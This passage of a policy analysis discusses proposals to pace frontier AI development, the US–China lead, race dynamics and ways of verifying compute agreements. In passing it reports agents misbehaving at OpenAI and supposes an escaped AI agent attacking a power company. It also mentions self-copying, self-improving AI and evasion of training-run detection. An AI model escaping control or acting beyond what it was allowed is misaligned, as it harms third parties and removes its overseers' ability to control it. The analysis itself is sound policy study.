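The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Evaluators give the model a passage of N tokens, see what probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next, and calculate

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

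A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects transformative new capabilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal and points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600. They score 0.80 and 0.63, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring uncertainty per character would avoid this problem.

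Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is measured after pretraining, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without changing the score. Anthropic has proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

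IFP proposes conditional pacing. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI through the economy. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP also wants the government to extend America's lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, fighting distillation and protecting model weights from theft. IFP has not set the thresholds, and it asks how much time policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential.

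| Proposal | What it would limit | What was in force by early December 2026 | Policy towards China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The speed of AI progress, especially AI's improvement of itself | Outside evaluators and voluntary steps at Anthropic | Negotiate on safety, keep and tighten export controls |
| Altman and Brockman | How capable AI may become relative to people | No agreed limit | Ask every frontier lab to make the same commitment |
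| IFP | Automated research above a risk threshold | No thresholds | Extend the lead, use talks to prepare verification |

If both countries observe the same limit on the speed of AI progress, the leader stays ahead. A shared limit on capability makes the leader wait while the follower catches up, so the lead eventually disappears even if nobody cheats. A Chinese lab that ignored the capability limit could overtake American labs that observed it. Altman and Brockman's proposal is therefore riskier for the American lead the longer each limit lasts.

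### Would Chinese labs slow down, and could they advance alone?

The objection to a slowdown rests on four premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. Chinese labs could keep advancing without newer American models to follow.
3. They would catch up before the slowdown ended.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that the slowdown avoids.

It is safest to assume that China would not slow down voluntarily. Beijing called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). In the essay proposing the plan, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, so Beijing had an obvious reason to see the plan as a way of holding it back. Chinese companies also need customers, and an American slowdown would give them a good opportunity to win some. A lack of chips or money might force them to slow down, but that could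 happen whatever American labs did.

It is less certain that Chinese companies could advance alone. On 15 September Bessent told Congress that they distil American closed models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). To the extent that they depend on distillation, an American slowdown would also slow China. Followers also learn from the leader's successes which research is worth the compute. Toner, Xiao and Ding described this slipstream effect in 2023.

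But Chinese labs can do a good deal on their own, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero. An American slowdown would also take time to affect them. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their research but still released the stronger models they reportedly already have, Chinese labs would have new material to copy for months. Withholding those models would make copying harder without slowing American research.

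### How much of the lead would be left?

A simple calculation shows how the loss depends on what Chinese labs can do alone. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let L be the American lead at the start, measured in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. The slowdown lasts T months, during which the leader works at a fraction s of that speed. The follower starts out progressing equally fast, but a share f of its progress depends on the leader and slows down with it. Then

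lead left = L − T(1 − f)(1 − s)

The leader makes sT months of progress. The follower makes (1 − f)T months by itself and fsT months by following the leader, and the formula gives the difference. Six to nine months seems a reasonable range for the lead at the end of 2026. If the lead is eight months, a one-year slowdown would leave the leads below, in months.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the leader | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops completely |
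|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0) | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Half (f = 0.5) | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| All (f = 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After a year at half speed, the United States would still lead by five months if half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, and by two months if none did. China would overtake the United States in only one of the nine cases, in which American progress stops completely and Chinese progress does not depend on it. Johnson described this case, but none of the American proposals includes a complete stop. If the lead were only six months to begin with, however, a year at half speed would eliminate it, provided Chinese labs could advance alone.

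Published estimates of the lag might not show the loss. If half of Chinese progress depends on the leader, a year at half speed in American labs would reduce their lead from eight months of full-speed progress to five. But the best Chinese model at the end of that year would match the level American labs had reached two months into the slowdown, so the lag measured by dates would have grown from eight months to ten.

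The formula assumes that every American lab slows down equally, but the frontier depends on whichever lab is fastest. It also omits theft, which could end the lead overnight because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model. Finally, it assumes that both sides move at a steady pace. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration holds for other American labs, half speed would only return them to roughly their pace before October 2025, and they would lose little of their lead if Chinese labs have not sped up. But if AI sped up a Chinese lab's research while American labs were holding theirs back, that lab could pull ahead much faster than the formula predicts.

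### A lead in compute

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October, argues that this kind of calculation uses the wrong lead. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the lead in compute is several years, and slower research would not use it up. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, for example by capping the compute that labs may spend on research. Labs could use the freed chips to serve customers, work on safety or defend networks.

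Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research can't be divided perfectly among more chips. The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab that capped research at 29 percent of its compute would progress as fast as its Chinese rival, because both would have the same amount for research. A cap of 57 percent would leave it twice its rival's amount, so it would still progress about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest of its compute for safety and security.

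Pacing is affordable on Parrack's figures, but the cheapest version, the second cap, would gain little time. It would slow research by only about a quarter, so a year of it would delay dangerous capabilities by about three months, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The first cap would nearly halve the lab's research speed.

His figures also give a rough value for f. The Chinese lag has mostly stayed between four and 14 months since 2023. If Parrack's ratio is right and applies to earlier years, Chinese labs working alone would have progressed about half as fast as American ones and fallen steadily further behind. In that case, following the leader must account for almost half of Chinese progress, which is close to the middle row of the table. This is only a plausible guess, because the American advantage in compute has changed over that time.

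Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. OpenAI's experience shows that haste can cause delays, but not that slower research would have prevented these particular failures. Parrack is more convincing about theft. American labs are not on track to protect their models against a foreign intelligence service, and extra time would help.

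Parrack considers three objections to the argument about compute, the first being that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. He writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. This is hard to reconcile with his other estimate. If the leading Chinese lab had 30 percent of China's compute, an American lab with 3.5 times as much would have about as much as all of China, and would need about half its chips to match half of China's total. A Chinese national project could therefore compete with a single American lab, though it would have to combine different kinds of chips in many places, some of them abroad. American labs might need to pool their compute in response, probably with the government's permission.

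Another objection is that the export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the ratio between the labs fell from 3.5 to 1.5, the advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2, and a capped American lab would soon be the slower one. This is a good reason to combine pacing with chip controls, as Amodei does. But failed controls would also shrink the lead without a slowdown, so the objection does not apply only to pacing.

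The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Washington could misjudge how far ahead it is, because estimates differ by months and companies conceal their best models. Spare compute would help American labs recover. If they fell four months behind and then returned to 1.9 times the Chinese speed, they would catch up in less than five months. That assumes they could resume full-speed research promptly, and that the leading Chinese lab had not begun to speed up by using AI that improves itself.

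Even if the two countries stayed level in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else, since (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17. The extra AI workers would help more with defending networks than with drones or submarine detection.

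### Caution in close races

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first appeared in 2013, offers a theory of why the length of a lead affects safety. It models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

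The teams may dislike each other to different degrees. The model calls this enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win by being less cautious than the leader by at least Δ. It prefers to lose as long as the leader's caution c satisfies

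(1 − e)c ≥ c − Δ, or c ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, its caution can be at most 0.3, which means at least a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, its caution can rise to 0.6. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which corresponds to enmity close to 1, where the leader has the least room for caution.

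The model supports both chip controls and better relations with Beijing, which people often treat as opposing policies. Chip controls lengthen the lead and better relations reduce enmity, and either change reduces the disadvantage of being cautious. In the model, China may also not be the main source of pressure on American labs, because Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking ability lasted only weeks in the spring of 2026, while its lead over Chinese labs was measured in months. An agreement among American labs would ease the closest race without requiring Chinese cooperation.

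Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just ahead knows how much caution it must give up to win. OpenAI and Anthropic could add to this pressure by publishing their perplexity scores, although they could hardly enforce a shared limit without comparing numbers. Their model is limited because it assumes a single winner and a single finish, whereas AI companies release one model after another. It also assumes that caution always slows development, which Parrack disputes.

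### Would losing the lead be worse?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities matter, how far ahead China would have to be and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also sees a contradiction in the argument, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, nobody can assume that the United States would still control it.

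His questions are fair, and the answers depend on what the AI is used for. Like an American lead, a Chinese lead of a few months would matter far more in cyberattacks than in weapons that take years to build. Bessent's claim fits a case in which the country that gets ahead can never be caught because its AI keeps accelerating. The danger of losing control would also be greatest then, because humans would have the least time to check each new system. OpenAI, writing about its own research, says labs should put certain safety standards first if they cannot meet them without slowing capability growth.

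The objection is stronger when it concerns what a unilateral slowdown can achieve. If an American lab waits but a Chinese lab reaches the same dangerous capability a few months later, the world gains only those months. According to the formula above, the leader can give up L/(1 − f) months of progress before the follower draws level. With an eight-month lead, that is eight months if Chinese labs can advance alone and 16 if half their progress depends on the leader. A two-year delay would require that share to be at least two thirds. Otherwise, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first or persuade China to slow down as well.

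## 2023 to 2026: attempts at agreement between Washington and Beijing

If China also slowed down, American labs could slow down for much longer without losing their lead. The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI since 2023. They have agreed on some principles and on a way to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its own labs may build.

### From Bletchley to Lima

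In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together but set no limits and appointed no inspectors. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading labs to test new models before release.

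Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start talks between their governments. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who has since joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. There was no second round under Biden. The two countries cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's non-binding resolution on AI.

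Biden and Xi reached their most specific agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to do the same. The two leaders did not define human control, so the wording would allow a system in which an officer has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

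### Trump and Xi

When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two official accounts and finds that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

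On 20 September, Scott Bessent, representing the United States, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, Xi visited the White House, where he said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

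After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House said both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's version of the agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, still uses "AI".

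The channel could help if an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company. Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing could block it sooner. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and Washington would have to admit a failure and reveal something about what its models can do. The governments have not said which incidents would require an alert, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would have required one, since both the attacker and the victim were American companies. In mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

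Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on chips rented by Chinese companies took effect. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

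Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons. However, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a joint text, so Bessent's summary is the main evidence for what they agreed.

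### What China wants

Xi presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their risk. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI. Its opposition to technological monopolies and to barriers that disrupt supply chains is aimed at American chip controls. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A forum in which these countries have a vote suits China, because many of them care more about getting cheap models than about the risk of superintelligence.

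China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States does. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Much of this concerns politics, because models must uphold "core socialist values". A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 includes a warning that humans could lose control of AI, but it is only guidance. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so regulators can keep a model off the market, but these rules do not stop a lab from using a dangerous one internally to build its successor.

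Beijing reacted to the American pacing proposals with suspicion. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The newspaper's article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cites no Chinese expert who disagrees. But Ma's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei has asked for tighter chip controls.

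Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, which now seems wrong. Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to protect its model weights better (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), but Beijing has no way to check this.

The same article describes a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, where senior Chinese advisers responded to the American labs. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace rather than a few company chiefs. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements but without holding back innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua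 University was more worried, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This concern overlaps with Amodei's greatest worry, AI that takes over its own development. An agreement on self-improving AI therefore seems more realistic than a general slowdown, although Gao advises the Chinese government and does not speak for it.

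Some Chinese scientists go further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua joined Western researchers in Beijing in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Zhang thinks China is only two to three months behind, so it is hard to dismiss his support for limits as an attempt to hold back a distant leader. Xi has praised Yao's work in a personal letter, which suggests Yao has some access to the leadership, but the government has not adopted his position.

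### How each side could check

An agreement between rivals needs a way to detect cheating before it changes the balance of power. When the lead is six to nine months, the rivals have to detect it within a few months.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from sales, customs and factory records | Growth in a country's total compute | Smuggled chips, hidden production, what the chips are doing |
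| Measuring data centres' power use, by meter or satellite | Large undeclared sites, sudden increases | Small or scattered sites, whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Inspections | The chips at a known site and the work they are doing | Unknown sites, work that stops before the visit |
| Records of training runs | False reports about a declared run | Undeclared runs |

Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report a run. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, such a run would need about 32,000 of them for three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts. An intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing a new site of that size. But a violator could spread the run over a year, using 8,000 chips and drawing only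 11 megawatts. DeepSeek's V3, which needed far less computation, ran on 2,048 chips that would have drawn about 3 megawatts.

Chip counts are too imprecise to expose such a run. The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's count alone is 3 million H100-equivalents, more than 90 times what the forbidden run would need. Nvidia's sales records would not help much, because about half of the chips in the central estimate were smuggled or made by Chinese companies. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones more reliably there, but the number already in use would remain uncertain.

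Inspectors at a known data centre would not need to check every chip. If they examine n randomly chosen chips and a share f is doing forbidden work, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of its training data, its code and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors could match the fingerprints to this record, then repeat a small part of the training to check that it produces the next copy. If 1 percent of the chips had been used to break the rules, examining a random 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The scheme would make it difficult to disguise a large run as several small ones, but it would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

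Inspections also create a risk of theft. American labs already struggle to protect their model weights and would not want Chinese inspectors near them, and Chinese labs would object to American inspectors. Both sides might accept inspectors from a third country, or a sealed device that reports only whether a training run complied with the agreement. The two governments have not tested either arrangement together.

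The larger problem is that training no longer consists mainly of one enormous run. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate text, as serving customers does, so power use may not reveal which is happening. Better methods, like those Moonshot used for K3, also weaken any fixed limit on compute, because they produce a better model with the same number of operations. A limit on AI that does AI research would be even harder to check from outside, because an agent improving a lab's training software looks much like one writing code for a bank. Only people inside the lab could tell the difference, which is why Amodei wants embedded evaluators.

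So far, Trump and Xi have mostly agreed on things that are even harder to verify than a slowdown in AI development. A software update could remove human control from a military system overnight, and satellites could not detect the change. Both governments still have their own reasons to keep a promise of human control, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But each would gain by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down.

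### Would a larger American lead help?

Amodei and IFP both want the United States to extend its lead and negotiate at the same time. They reason that Beijing will have more reason to end the race if it cannot win, and that chip controls give Washington something to offer in return. But Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say the Trump administration asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that more restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

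The history of nuclear weapons does not clearly support either view. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But they had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States had about six times as many warheads.

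The few AI talks so far count slightly against the case for a large lead. By Epoch AI's measure, the Chinese lag was longest in May 2024, the month of the fruitless meeting in Geneva. The two sides agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, two months after K3 brought Chinese models closest to Western ones. This is weak evidence, because much else changed in between, including the American president and the danger the models posed.

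The effect of a longer lead on Beijing's willingness to accept limits probably depends on the kind of limit. Beijing might be more willing to accept the limits on capability that OpenAI proposes, because they would let China catch up, and less willing to accept Amodei's limits on speed, because they would keep China behind.

It could also make Washington less willing. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead, that he wanted "to keep it that way" and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Xi has publicly asked for more cooperation on safety than Trump has. Nobody knows whether China would accept a verified slowdown, because the United States has not offered one.

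### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the United States and China together. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

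The day before, the heads of UK AISI had written to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If they are right, an independent check can find some dangerous behaviour but cannot certify that a model is safe.

In early December the Compact was still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting it ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20 normally works by consensus, and Trump had rejected global regulation less than two weeks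 before Burnham's announcement.

Disclosure of incidents has the best chance of being agreed of the four parts, since Washington and Beijing have already accepted a version of it. Independent checks would be harder to negotiate, but Britain could help because UK AISI has tested the leading models of both countries. If the United States or China refused, Burnham could still sign the Compact with a smaller group of countries. They could require safety checks on models sold in their markets, but they would have little power over what American and Chinese labs build and use internally.
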